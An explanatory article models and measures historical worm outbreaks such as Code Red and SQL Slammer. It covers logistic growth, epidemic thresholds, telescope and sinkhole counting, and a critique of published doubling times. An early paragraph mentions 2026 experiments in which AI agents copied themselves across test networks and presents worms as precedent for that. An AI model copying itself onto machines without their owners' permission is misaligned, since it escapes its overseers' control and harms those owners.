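# Computer worm epidemics as measurements of how fast software can spread

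## How worms spread and how their growth is modelled and counted

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without human action. A virus needs human help to spread, such as someone opening a file or lending out a diskette. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, makes the same distinction. The first worm to cause widespread trouble was the Morris worm, a 99-line program that Robert T. Morris released onto the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. It reached thousands of machines and disrupted connections for many days. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

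By 2001 researchers were recording stray traffic to large blocks of unused internet addresses, so they captured the growth of several later worms in detail, in places minute by minute. Those records show roughly how fast each worm doubled, how many machines it reached and how long it lasted. In 2026 researchers had AI agents copy themselves across test networks, which gave the records a second use, because worms are the obvious precedent for software that copies itself onto machines without their owners' permission.

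### The growth equation

A host is a computer or device that a worm has infected or could infect. To infect a host, the worm needs an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a software flaw to take control. The worm's vulnerable population is all the hosts that have that flaw and that the worm can reach. The size of this population, N, is the maximum number of hosts the worm can infect.

Worms find vulnerable hosts by scanning, which means sending probes to network addresses. In the simplest scheme, each copy picks addresses at random from all of IPv4. IPv4 addresses are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^32 of them, or about 4.29 billion. Most probes go to addresses where nothing answers or to machines without the flaw. Occasionally a probe reaches a vulnerable host, the exploit works, and a new copy of the worm starts sending probes too.

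Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, turned this loop into an equation. Let a be the share of the vulnerable population that the worm has infected, so that the number of infected hosts is N a. Let K be the initial growth rate: the number of new infections per infected host per unit of time while nearly all vulnerable hosts are still uninfected. As the epidemic goes on, a growing share of successful hits land on hosts that already carry the worm, and those hits add nothing. Only the fraction 1 − a still counts, so each infected host now produces K(1 − a) new infections per unit of time. Over a short interval dt the new infections are

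N da = (N a) × K (1 − a) dt

and dividing both sides by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists and ecologists used long before anyone wrote a worm. To solve it, put everything containing a on one side, da / (a(1 − a)) = K dt, and integrate. The left side becomes ln(a / (1 − a)), so

ln(a / (1 − a)) = K (t − T)

where T is the moment at which half the population carries the worm. Solving for a gives the S-shaped curve:

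a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

The logarithmic form is more useful for checking data. In this model, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts, a / (1 − a), grows exponentially throughout, even after the number of infected hosts has started to level off. If a worm follows the model, a plot of the logarithm of this ratio against time is a straight line with slope K.

Well before T, the factor 1 − a is close to 1 and the number of infected hosts grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K. The curve is steepest when half the vulnerable hosts are infected. Growth then slows because fewer uninfected hosts remain to find, and the curve levels off with nearly the whole vulnerable population infected.

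A worm that starts on one of N hosts takes ln(N − 1) / K to infect half of them, or about ln(N) / K when N is large. This is because the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts grows exponentially at rate K, and it has to rise from 1/(N − 1) at the start to 1 at the halfway point. Since the time depends on the logarithm of N, the size of the population matters little. At the same K, a worm takes only 1.75 times as long to infect half of a population of ten million as half of a population of ten thousand.

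### What K is made of

For a worm that scans IPv4 at random, K follows from two numbers. Each probe has a chance of N / 2^32 of reaching a vulnerable host. If an infected host sends s probes per second, it reaches s times that many vulnerable hosts per second:

K = sN / 2^32

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, give the same expression under the name of contact rate.

Suppose a worm has a million vulnerable hosts to infect, and each infected host sends ten probes per second. About one probe in 4,295 finds a vulnerable host, so a single copy makes a new infection roughly every seven minutes. The rate K is 0.00233 per second, or 8.4 per hour. Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of about 1.8 per hour to the July 2001 Code Red outbreak. The invented worm's doubling time is just under five minutes, and it has infected half the vulnerable hosts after 99 minutes.

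The modelled worm takes 66 minutes to reach the first 10,000 hosts, one per cent of the population, and another 66 to go from one per cent to 99 per cent. Staniford and colleagues made the same point about the real curve, noting that the first 10,000 or so infections dominate the time a worm needs. The smooth equation also leaves out luck. The first copy makes its first hit after seven minutes on average, but it could as easily need two minutes or fifteen. Early luck shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its slope, which is one reason to compare worms by K or doubling time rather than by the hours from release to saturation.

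A random-scanning worm spreads faster when there are more vulnerable hosts, because K increases with N. Staniford and colleagues also remark that the pace of the epidemic depends only on K, not on the number of machines, which is right for the logistic equation but can mislead for a random scanner. If the invented worm had two million vulnerable hosts instead of one million, it would reach the halfway point in 52 minutes instead of 99, despite having twice as many hosts to infect, because targets would be denser and each copy would waste fewer probes. Repairing machines ahead of time therefore slows the worm as well as reducing the number of hosts it can infect.

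The size of the address space matters just as much. IPv6, the successor to IPv4, has 2^128 addresses. With that number in the denominator, K for the invented worm falls to about 3 × 10^−32 per second, so random scanning would in practice never find a target. A worm in such a space would have to find its targets some other way, and the formula would no longer describe its spread.

### Removal, and the threshold below which an epidemic dies

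So far hosts only enter the infected group, but in practice their owners also remove them from it, by disinfecting or patching them. Disinfection removes the worm but leaves the host open to reinfection. Patching repairs the flaw, which takes the host out of the vulnerable population permanently. Code Red lived only in a machine's memory, so restarting the machine removed the worm but left the flaw. Moore and colleagues report that on 19 July 2001 infection attempts were so frequent that many machines were infected while their owners were still installing the patch.

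Suppose owners disinfect infected hosts at a rate d, so that a host stays infected for a time 1/d on average. The equation gains a loss term:

da/dt = K a (1 − a) − d a

Early on, when a is small, this is close to (K − d) a. The infection grows if K is larger than d and dies out if K is smaller, so K = d is the epidemic threshold. K/d is the number of other hosts that one infected host infects before somebody cleans it, when almost every other host is uninfected. An epidemic needs that number to exceed one. Above the threshold, the infected share settles below 100 per cent, at 1 − d/K, where new infections and disinfections balance.

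Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, at IBM, applied epidemic models of this kind to computer viruses in papers of 1991 and 1993. Thousands of viruses existed for the DOS operating system, but when Kephart and White tracked incidents across several hundred thousand office PCs, they found fewer than a tenth of the known viruses, and those took months or years to become common. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, report simulations of 100 machines. With an infection rate five times the removal rate, the virus spread and then levelled off (the equation above would put the level at 80 machines). With an infection rate ten per cent below the removal rate, it infected a handful of machines and then disappeared. They add that even above the threshold, a virus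 may die out by chance before it becomes established.

The invented worm shows that a random scanner can start far above the epidemic threshold. If owners disinfect each infected machine after a day on average, which is quick, K/d is about 200. The worm still saturates within hours, and disinfection alone leaves 99.5 per cent of the vulnerable population infected at any given moment, because a cleaned machine catches the worm again within minutes. Patching works better because it lowers N, and K with it, but owners would have to patch all but about 5,000 of the million vulnerable hosts to bring K down to d. The threshold therefore begins to matter for fast scanning worms only over weeks and months, as patches accumulate.

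*Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, 2006) analyses arbitrary networks, in which a host may be able to reach only some of the others. Hosts are susceptible, infected or removed, and a removed host cannot catch the infection again. A small initial outbreak stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists which hosts connect to which. If every host has the same number of neighbours, the spectral radius equals that number. Random scanning is an extreme case, in which each vulnerable host has all N − 1 others as neighbours and probes each one at a rate of s / 2^32. A small outbreak then stays small if d > s(N − 1) / 2^32, which for large N is again d > K.

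The models with removal are better developed mathematically than they are supported by evidence. In *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin observe that most earlier work comparing malware with pathogens in this way relied on theoretical analysis and simulation, and they set out to fit such a model to real data.

### Telescopes and sinkholes

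Researchers cannot inspect every machine on the internet, so they have to infer how many are infected. For a worm that scans at random, the main instrument is the network telescope, a large block of unused addresses whose incoming traffic reveals which hosts are scanning. Because no machines use these addresses, almost all the traffic sent to them consists of probes, mistakes or side effects of attacks elsewhere. A telescope that covers a fraction p of IPv4 addresses receives, on average, that fraction of all random probes.

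The telescope at the University of California San Diego, which recorded Code Red, Witty and Conficker, covers about 1/256 of all addresses. CAIDA, the research group that runs it, says in *The UCSD Network Telescope* that it generally detects a newly infected host within 30 seconds if the host sends ten packets a second. In their report on telescopes, Moore and colleagues put the average wait for a block of this size at 25.6 seconds, with 95 per cent of such hosts detected within 1.3 minutes. The average wait rises to 1.8 hours for a block of 65,536 addresses, 19 days for 256 addresses and more than 13 years for a single address.

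This delay distorts the observed curve. If the observer counts a host as infected from its first probe into the telescope, the count lags behind the true number of infected hosts, and the lag is worse for smaller telescopes. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and ten probes per second. The curve observed through the large telescope matched the real one, but the curve observed through the block of 65,536 addresses was late and had lost its logistic shape.

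Counting probes instead of hosts avoids the lag, because the number of probes arriving per second is proportional to the number of hosts infected at that moment. Staniford and colleagues fitted their model to probe counts for this reason. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a fit to probe counts still worked with a telescope of only 256 addresses. However, probe counts depend on s and N only through their product, so a thousand hosts sending ten probes per second each produce the same counts as ten thousand sending one. Since K is this product divided by 2^32, probe counts can determine a worm's growth rate but not its population size. Separating s from N requires an estimate of s, for instance from the number of probes that individual hosts send into the telescope, divided by p.

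A big outbreak can also overload the telescope's own connection, so the measured rate is too low just when the worm is most active. If the worm scans some addresses more than others, the telescope's effective size changes. Without analysing the code, an observer cannot distinguish a worm that scans half the address space from one that scans all of it twice as fast.

Many worms make infected hosts contact a server for instructions, often by looking up internet domain names that the worm's code generates. Defenders who work out those names in advance can take control of them and direct the hosts to a sinkhole, a server of their own that logs every contact. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used such logs to follow Conficker's years-long decline. Each entry records the infected machine's address and the time. The logs cover most of the infected population every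 day, whereas a telescope receives only a small sample of the worm's probes. A sinkhole also records hosts that have stopped scanning, but it misses hosts behind firewalls that block the outgoing contact, and it records nothing when it is down. The Conficker sinkhole had outages of hours and once of several weeks, which appear in the raw data as sudden drops in the infected population. To remove such errors, Asghari and colleagues compared each weekly value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of values furthest from it.

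### One machine, many addresses, and the reverse

Both instruments record addresses, which do not reliably identify machines. Internet providers change their customers' addresses, in some networks every day, so a host that stays infected for a week can appear in the logs as several hosts. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues recorded about two million addresses spreading Code Red, but only 143,000 were active in the busiest ten minutes. Some of the difference comes from machines that were switched off or cleaned, but much of it comes from machines that changed address, since many small networks showed up to fifteen times as many infected addresses in total as they had at any one time.

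Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, measured how far address counts overstate the number of devices. They used RIPE Atlas, a set of small measuring devices that volunteers keep plugged in at home, because each device reports a permanent identifier along with its current address. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number of devices over one day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. These devices are nearly always on, and the researchers chose networks mainly in Europe and North America, so the multipliers will not carry over exactly to a worm, but address counts will still be too high. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, took control of Torpig, a network of infected machines, for ten days and could compare addresses with machine identifiers. Böck and colleagues cite their finding that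 daily address counts were 36.5 per cent too high.

The size of the error also varies by country. Asghari and colleagues note that a Dutch subscriber may keep an address for months, while a German subscriber typically gets a new one every 24 hours. Ranking the two countries by addresses seen per week therefore makes Germany look far more infected than it is.

Address sharing, by contrast, lowers the count, so the number of addresses is not a reliable upper bound on the number of infected machines. The machines behind a home or office router usually share one public address, and some providers put many customers behind a single address. Asghari and colleagues dropped India from their comparison because they had no way to correct for this. Böck and colleagues say there is no method for counting infected machines behind a shared address without identifiers from the malware itself.

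A common way to deal with changing addresses is to count them over a short window. Asghari and colleagues counted addresses per hour, which misses every machine that makes no contact in that hour. They accepted the low totals because they wanted rates of decline. If the hourly count is always about the same fraction of the real population, the fraction cancels out of any growth or decline rate. Another method is to take the largest number of addresses active at the same time. That was almost exact for the always-on devices, but when Böck and colleagues simulated observers who detected each device in only half of the hours, the better version of this method found 63 per cent of the devices over a day.

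The CARDCount method corrects the total number of addresses seen, using data on how long each provider lets an address last. If addresses last a time d and the observation lasts a time T, one machine appears under 1 + T/d addresses on average. With daily changes and a week of observation, that makes eight addresses rather than seven, because the week usually starts and ends partway through an address's day. Dividing the total by this average gave between 91 and 98 per cent of the true count, and the result hardly changed when the observers caught only 30 per cent of devices in any hour. The method undercounts when machines stay infected only briefly, because seven machines infected for a day each look much like one machine infected for a week.

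The cumulative number of infected addresses is a fairly reliable estimate of the number of infected machines when a worm saturates within hours, because few hosts have time to change address, although shared addresses still cause errors. It is a very poor estimate when the worm persists for years.

### Where a real worm can depart from the curve

The logistic curve assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every infected host is equally likely to reach every vulnerable one. Firewalls break this assumption, and so does a worm that tries addresses near its own more often. Such a worm can spread quickly through a network full of vulnerable machines but take a long time to reach the next network. Staniford and colleagues thought its spread much harder to model, since it depends on where the vulnerable machines cluster. In the extreme case where people share software only within small circles, White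 and colleagues found that the global spread of a virus can be roughly linear rather than exponential, because the infected machines in each circle soon have no new ones to infect.

The model also assumes that the scan rate is constant across hosts and over time. Real machines have different connection speeds, but this matters little as long as the average scan rate stays constant. The average can fall during an outbreak if copies of the worm compete for the same network links, as those of SQL Slammer did in 2003. The growth curve then flattens early, and an observer who mistakes this for saturation will underestimate N, the number of vulnerable hosts.

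The models also assume a fixed N, but owners patch machines, buy new ones, and switch office computers off at night. Most of these changes hardly matter over a few hours, but they matter a good deal over weeks, and over years no single N or K can describe the epidemic. Asghari and colleagues tried several epidemic models on almost six years of Conficker data. The basic model with removal fitted reasonably well, but it allows no reinfection, and Conficker kept reinfecting company networks. For some countries, quite different combinations of infection and removal rates fitted the same curve equally well. The researchers eventually abandoned these models and described the curve as a logistic rise joined to an exponential decline, without modelling the mechanism behind it.

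## Code Red (2001): growth that followed a logistic curve

Code Red infected machines running Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published a flaw in IIS on 18 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the worm appeared on 12 July. Two eEye researchers, Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret, spent a night analyzing it and named it after the caffeinated drink that kept them awake.

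The worm scanned for new hosts from the 1st to the 19th of each month. From the 20th to the 28th it sent traffic to the White House website instead, and then it lay dormant until the next month. Researchers could therefore observe two separate outbreaks of the same program, on 19 July and 1 August, with eleven days in between for owners to repair their machines.

### The same worm with and without a fixed seed

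The first version hardly spread. A program usually calculates random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and this version always used the same one. Every copy therefore tried the same addresses in the same order, so a newly infected host began with addresses that older copies had already probed.

Stuart Staniford analyzed how this affects growth in *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread* (2001), a message to a security mailing list. If all copies go through one list at about the same pace, none of them overtakes the first. The whole worm then finds new hosts only as fast as a single copy would, at K(1 − a) per hour, however many machines it has infected. The number of infected hosts therefore grows linearly, and very slowly because K is tiny compared with N.

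Moore and colleagues could follow this version closely because 23 of the addresses near the start of its lists were among those their telescope monitored. Each newly infected host probed all 23 within its first fifteen minutes. The first three hosts to do so, which seemed to be in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Atlanta and the Chinese city of Foshan, were not on the worm's lists. The researchers concluded that whoever released the worm had infected those three directly.

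At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a second version began to spread. It was almost the same program, but each copy now started from a different seed. By midnight UTC, when it was programmed to stop spreading, it had infected more than 359,000 hosts.

Staniford inferred from the growth curve that a new version of the worm existed, before anyone had disassembled it. He was writing less than eight hours after the worm stopped. When he extended his fitted curve backwards, the number of infected hosts in the early hours of 19 July was negligible, so the worm behind the surge could not have been circulating for days. He called this "late night, hasty math", but disassembly later confirmed the conclusion.

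### Counting the hosts of 19 July

Moore and colleagues combined records from three blocks of addresses. The largest was the San Diego telescope, and the other two, at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, had 65,536 addresses each, according to *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001). The team counted a host as infected once it had sent two web connection requests to addresses where no machine existed. Requiring a second request excluded most of the stray traffic from denial-of-service attacks with forged sender addresses.

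New infections had just reached a little over 2,000 hosts per minute when the count became less reliable. At 16:30 UTC the university installed a filter to relieve the congestion that the worm was causing, and the filter cut off the telescope's monitor. From then on, the team's only data for the telescope's addresses were sampled traffic records from the filtering router, with a gap between 16:51 and 17:21. The two Berkeley blocks went on recording probes, but they were too small to pick up new hosts promptly. As a result, nobody knows how long the peak in new infections lasted. The published graph's spike of 7,700 hosts in a single minute is only the backlog from the gap.

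Changing addresses, which later made the August totals unreliable, distort the July count much less. Moore and colleagues judged that address counts stop being accurate after about 24 hours, and the July outbreak lasted fourteen hours. Shared addresses are harder to rule out as a source of error. The July list includes 390 addresses from a range that only private networks use. The researchers took these to be machines with both an internal and an external connection, and suspected that the worm had infected many more machines on the networks behind them. They tried to recognise shared addresses by their unusually high probe rates, but the rates of individual machines varied too much for this to work except in obvious cases.

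### The fit

Staniford first used hourly scan counts that Ken Eichmann had collected at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio. The site received around 13,300 scans an hour, the ordinary background level, until 08:00 local time. The hourly count then rose to 16,819, 36,589, 116,083, 295,348, 466,542 and 520,973, and stayed near 514,000 after that. Staniford fitted a logistic curve by hand and got K = 1.8 per hour.

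The straight-line test from the growth equation gives the same answer. The test here uses 13,300 as the background and the average of the last three hours, about 516,000, as the ceiling. From the first hour of visible growth to the fifth, the logarithm of the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts rises by 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 and 2.0 in successive hours. If growth were perfectly logistic, it would rise by the same amount each hour. The increases are uneven, and the last depends heavily on the chosen ceiling, but they show no trend and average 1.8.

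Moore and colleagues fitted the same equation to their count of infected hosts and got K = 1.6 per hour, with N = 360,000 and the halfway point at 16:00 UTC. Growth was exponential from 11:00 until the monitor failed. A logistic curve is steepest at its halfway point, where the rate of new infections is KN/4. The fitted values give a peak of 2,400 hosts per minute, reasonably close to the observed peak of just over 2,000.

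The scan rate is harder to reconcile with the fit. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes per second from each host. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula K = sN/2^32 then gives 3.3 per hour, about twice the fitted value. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* gives Code Red's scan rate as about 6 per second, which lowers K to 1.8 per hour. The two scan rates probably differ because a computer normally repeats a connection request when nothing answers. Telescope addresses never answer, so the telescope may have received two or three packets for each address the worm tried.

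Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that each copy ran 99 scanning threads in parallel, and that a thread that got no answer waited 21 seconds before moving on. If every attempt timed out, a host would try 99/21, or 4.7, new addresses per second. Some addresses answer or refuse at once, so 6 per second is plausible. A faster connection would hardly have raised this rate, so Staniford's assumption of one constant K for all hosts was more reasonable than it sounds.

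### A doubling time of 23 minutes or 37

A growth rate of 1.8 per hour means a doubling time of ln 2/1.8 hours, or 23 minutes. Yet *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes. The journal version, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), repeats the figure, and Weaver and colleagues round it to 40 on their slides. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, three of the six researchers on both papers, had published the value of 1.8 themselves.

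None of these documents shows how the authors arrived at 37 minutes, but the fitted rates suggest an answer:

| Fit | K per hour | Doubling time, ln 2/K | 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, Staniford and colleagues | 1.8 | 23 min | 33 min |
| July, Moore and colleagues | 1.6 | 26 min | 37.5 min |
| August, Staniford and colleagues | 0.7 | 59 min | 86 min |

The figure of 37 minutes matches 1/K for CAIDA's July fit, which is the time an exponentially growing population takes to increase by a factor of e, about 2.7. This is 44 per cent longer than the doubling time. The Slammer report estimates that each copy of Slammer infected 7 hosts per minute at first, and equates this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. One seventh of a minute is 8.6 seconds, whereas the doubling time at that rate is (ln 2)/7 of a minute, or 5.9 seconds. The report therefore seems to use 1/K for both worms, in which case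 its comparison of their speeds still holds.

Eichmann's counts also support the shorter doubling time. With the background subtracted, scans grew about 29-fold over the first two hours of visible growth, doubling every 25 minutes. A doubling time of 37 minutes would have produced less than a tenfold increase. The best estimate for July is therefore 23 to 26 minutes, depending on which fit is used.

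### Whose machines they were

Professionally run web servers were a minority of the infected machines, even though the worm exploited a flaw in web server software. Moore and colleagues looked up the registered names of hosts active in the first week of August and sorted them by type. More than half had no name, and another 23 per cent had names that didn't indicate a type. Home broadband and dial-up connections made up 21 per cent of all hosts, and recognisable web servers only 0.5 per cent. The internet providers with the most infected addresses in July served homes and small businesses. The United States had 44 per cent of the hosts, South Korea 11 per cent, China 5 per cent and Taiwan 4 per cent.

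The number of active hosts also rose and fell each day. The pattern became clear when the researchers estimated each host's time zone from its longitude and plotted the counts by local time. Infected hosts became active around 8 in the morning and dropped off through the afternoon and evening, with somewhat fewer active at weekends. Since companies usually leave their web servers on overnight, these hosts were probably office desktops running IIS without the user's knowledge, so the number of machines that could catch the worm rose and fell with the working day.

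### The return on 1 August

Staniford and colleagues explain that hosts with wrong clocks kept scanning after the date when the worm was programmed to stop. These hosts kept the worm active until 1 August, when its scanning phase resumed everywhere. The second outbreak was slower, with K at about 0.7 per hour and a doubling time of about an hour. CAIDA had recorded some 275,000 infected addresses by midnight. In the busiest hour it recorded 29,710 new ones, about a quarter of the July peak rate.

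The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues attributed the lower rate to a smaller number of targets. For a random scanner, K is proportional to N, and K had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7, or 39 per cent of its earlier value. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the intervening eleven days.

Other evidence suggests a smaller fall in the number of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues tested machines directly and found that owners had patched about 32 per cent by the time the worm returned, leaving about 68 per cent vulnerable. The August address count was 77 per cent of July's. The peak rates, however, suggest that the number fell by about half. The peak rate is KN/4 and K is proportional to N, so the peak varies with the square of N, and a peak one quarter as high implies half the population.

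The daily cycle would explain much of this disagreement. Growth depends on how many vulnerable machines are switched on at once, while a 24-hour count includes every machine that appears during the day. In July the steep part of the curve coincided with the European afternoon and the American morning. In August the worm restarted at midnight UTC, when offices were closed in Europe and closed or closing in America. It may have grown more slowly partly because many of its targets were off. Some internet providers had also begun to block web traffic to and from their customers, which protects unpatched machines without changing the survey result. K is a good measure of how fast the worm grew in each outbreak, but estimates of patching based on it are probably too high.

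### How quickly owners repaired their machines

Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues drew 10,000 addresses at random from the 359,000 infected on 19 July and sent each a request that revealed the software version and whether the machine had the patch. In the last week of July the number of patched machines grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy newspaper and television coverage and warnings that the worm would return. After 1 August the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent.

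The worm's return thus seems to have prompted more repairs than the warnings did. On the evening of 1 August, CAIDA's k claffy wrote in *Code Red growth stats* (2001) that the news coverage appeared to have slightly increased patching. The number of infected hosts had just started to rise again after a dip, and claffy passed on the possible explanation that administrators might have rebooted their servers and gone home at five thinking they had solved the problem, after which the servers were infected again. The August increase in patching cannot be credited to Code Red alone, however, because another worm that used the same flaw arrived three days later.

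Patching varied greatly by country. By 14 August owners had patched 66 per cent of the machines in the United Kingdom and 60 per cent in the United States, but only 20 per cent in South Korea, 15 per cent in Taiwan and 13 per cent in China. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with countries where English is not the main language. American universities and colleges did best, patching 81 per cent of hosts under the .edu domain.

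These percentages cover only machines that answered. At one large German provider 81 per cent of the requests timed out, and at AOL 61 per cent were refused. Some of those addresses no longer belonged to the same customer. At others the owner had probably switched off the web server or put it behind a filter, and either step also keeps the worm out. The survey may therefore understate how many hosts the worm could no longer infect.

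Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers every month, got a far more encouraging result from a different population. Keith Ward reported in *Code Red: Blessing in Disguise?* (2001) that 34 per cent of the IIS servers Netcraft examined were vulnerable in July and only 2 per cent in August. Netcraft credited the drop to Code Red and a cumulative patch from Microsoft, and thought that many e-commerce sites had patched for the first time. Both surveys can be right, because Netcraft examined websites that somebody ran on purpose, while CAIDA sampled addresses that the worm had already infected, most of them apparently desktops and home machines. The people responsible for public websites heard about the worm and acted within weeks, but many owners of the other machines did not know they had a web server to patch.

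### A rival worm and a long afterlife

The worm that appeared on 4 August was unrelated to Code Red, but became known as CodeRedII because its code contained that name. Unlike Code Red, it survived a reboot, and it installed a backdoor that let others control the machine. It sent only one probe in eight to a random internet address and the rest to addresses near its own, which makes the logistic model a poor guide to its growth and made the worm hard to count. CodeRedII ran three or six times as many scanning threads as Code Red, depending on the system's language, but the telescope contained no vulnerable hosts that could have probed nearby addresses. Moore and colleagues saw no change in the total probe rate when it appeared, and could not tell the two worms apart without recording packet contents. They cite an Arbor Networks study that found three CodeRedII probes for every Code Red probe,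 but warn that the ratio would differ from place to place.

The two worms competed for the same machines, and Staniford and colleagues report that CodeRedII suppressed Code Red for a time. CodeRedII's code made it stop on 1 October. Code Red had nearly exhausted its hosts within a day, yet it came back every month, each time somewhat stronger. The researchers could not explain the increase but suggested that people were connecting new vulnerable machines, since Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default. By the time they published, their monitors at the Berkeley laboratory had confirmed attacks from 139,000 different Code Red addresses.

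### The late slowdown on 19 July

In the July data, hourly scan counts from two separate networks fell steadily from about 20:00 UTC until the worm stopped at midnight. The plain logistic model cannot reproduce this decline because it assumes that infected hosts stay infected, so the number of scans can rise or level off but never fall.

Zou and colleagues built their two-factor model to account for this. The first factor is human countermeasures: owners clean infected machines, patch vulnerable ones and block the worm's traffic. The second is congestion, which they thought slowed the scanning of every copy as the outbreak grew. They divide the N hosts into four groups: S are still vulnerable, I are infected and scanning, R have left the epidemic after an infection, and Q have left it without ever catching the worm. The number ever infected is J = I + R. The equations are

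dS/dt = −β S I − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γ I

dQ/dt = μ S J

β = β₀ (1 − I/N)^η

Here β is the infection rate for each pair of an infected and a vulnerable host, so β₀N corresponds to K. The constant γ is the rate at which owners clean or disconnect infected machines. In the third equation, protection spreads rather like an infection, because people patch faster as they hear of more infected machines. The exponent η determines how strongly congestion slows the worm. When γ, μ and η are all zero, the model becomes the plain logistic.

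The number of infected hosts now changes at the rate (βS − γ)I. It grows while βS is greater than γ, and starts to fall when too few vulnerable hosts remain or scanning has become too slow. With N = 1,000,000, β₀ = 0.8/N, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06/N and η = 3, the number of active hosts peaks and then falls in a way that closely matches the observed decline. A hundred simulation runs with a million hosts differed by at most 0.23 per cent of the population, which supports the use of smooth equations for an outbreak this large.

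Zou and colleagues read from CAIDA's graph that more than 150,000 of the infected hosts had stopped probing before midnight. That number is probably somewhat too high, because CAIDA counted a host as inactive from its last recorded probe. The telescope provided only sampled records after 16:30, so a host's last recorded probe could come well before its last real one. Even so, some hosts certainly dropped out, so a model in which they never leave cannot be right for the evening of 19 July.

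The evidence for the rest of the model is weaker. Its five parameters were chosen to fit the data, and the paper acknowledges that there was no way to determine such values in advance. The paper also presents it as a success that growth in its model slows when about 50 per cent of hosts are infected, against about 80 per cent in the plain logistic model. But the plain logistic curve is also steepest at 50 per cent, and its bend only looks later to the eye.

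The models differ most in their estimates of how much of the vulnerable population the worm had reached. Staniford and colleagues thought it was close to saturation when it stopped. Zou and colleagues concluded that it had infected only about 60 per cent of the vulnerable machines online by 19:00 UTC. Sixty per cent of the million vulnerable machines they assumed would be 600,000, far more than the 359,000 hosts that CAIDA counted in the whole day, so the percentage comes from the shape of the fitted curve, not from a count.

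The August outbreak provides a rough independent check on how much of the vulnerable population the worm had infected in July. It infected 275,000 addresses on 1 August and, according to Moore and colleagues, approached saturation. If about 68 per cent of the original population was still unpatched, that population was around 404,000, and the worm had infected 89 per cent of it by midnight on 19 July. This estimate ignores new machines and assumes that the machines the worm missed in July were patched at the same rate as those it infected. The result is still closer to Staniford's conclusion, even allowing for the hosts that the worm gained between 19:00 and midnight.

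The congestion term is the most doubtful part of the fitted model. In the model, the number of scanning hosts peaks at about 40 per cent of the population, where the factor (1 − I/N)³ has cut each copy's infection rate to roughly a fifth. If scanning had slowed that much, Eichmann's site should have received fewer scans from each source as the outbreak peaked. Scans per source instead rose from 4.3 in the hour from 11:00 local time, when the worm was still growing fast, to 4.6 in the hour from 14:00 and 5.7 in the hour from 16:00. Hourly totals are too crude to rule out a modest slowdown, but they are hard to reconcile with a fivefold one.

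The worm did make some routers fail, and Zou and colleagues cite the manufacturer Cisco on devices that ran out of memory and restarted. It is less clear how much the worm slowed the internet as a whole, because a train had caught fire in a Baltimore tunnel the day before and melted a major fibre-optic cable, according to Internet News' *Code Red Worm Squirms Quietly*. The network engineer Sean Donelan compared measurements from tens of thousands of networks and reported in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* (2001) that the accident and the worm had almost identical effects on delays and lost packets.

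People switching off their office computers may account for part of the decline. The scans fell between 20:00 and midnight UTC, four to eight in the evening on the American east coast and the middle of the night in much of Europe. In August, CAIDA found that infected machines disappeared at those local hours for this reason. Switching off a machine stops its scanning without any patch, filter or congestion, and also clears the worm from memory. Zou and colleagues did not include a daily cycle in their model, so we can't tell from its good fit how much of the evening decline came from people fighting the worm and how much from these routine shutdowns.

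## SQL Slammer (2003): doubling every 8.5 seconds

SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It infected computers running Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software or its desktop edition. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, in July 2002.

Moore and colleagues estimated that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They gave Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, although fits to its growth curve imply 23 to 26. After roughly three minutes Slammer was sending more than 55 million probes per second, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90 per cent of the vulnerable hosts. The team recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which they regarded as a minimum.

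### One packet and no reply

Code Red spent most of its time waiting for addresses to answer its connection requests. Slammer used UDP, which lets a computer send data without first setting up a connection. The worm was 376 bytes long, or 404 with packet headers, and a single packet served as the probe, the exploit and the new copy of the worm. Each copy ran a short loop that picked an address, sent the packet and moved on to the next address without waiting for a reply.

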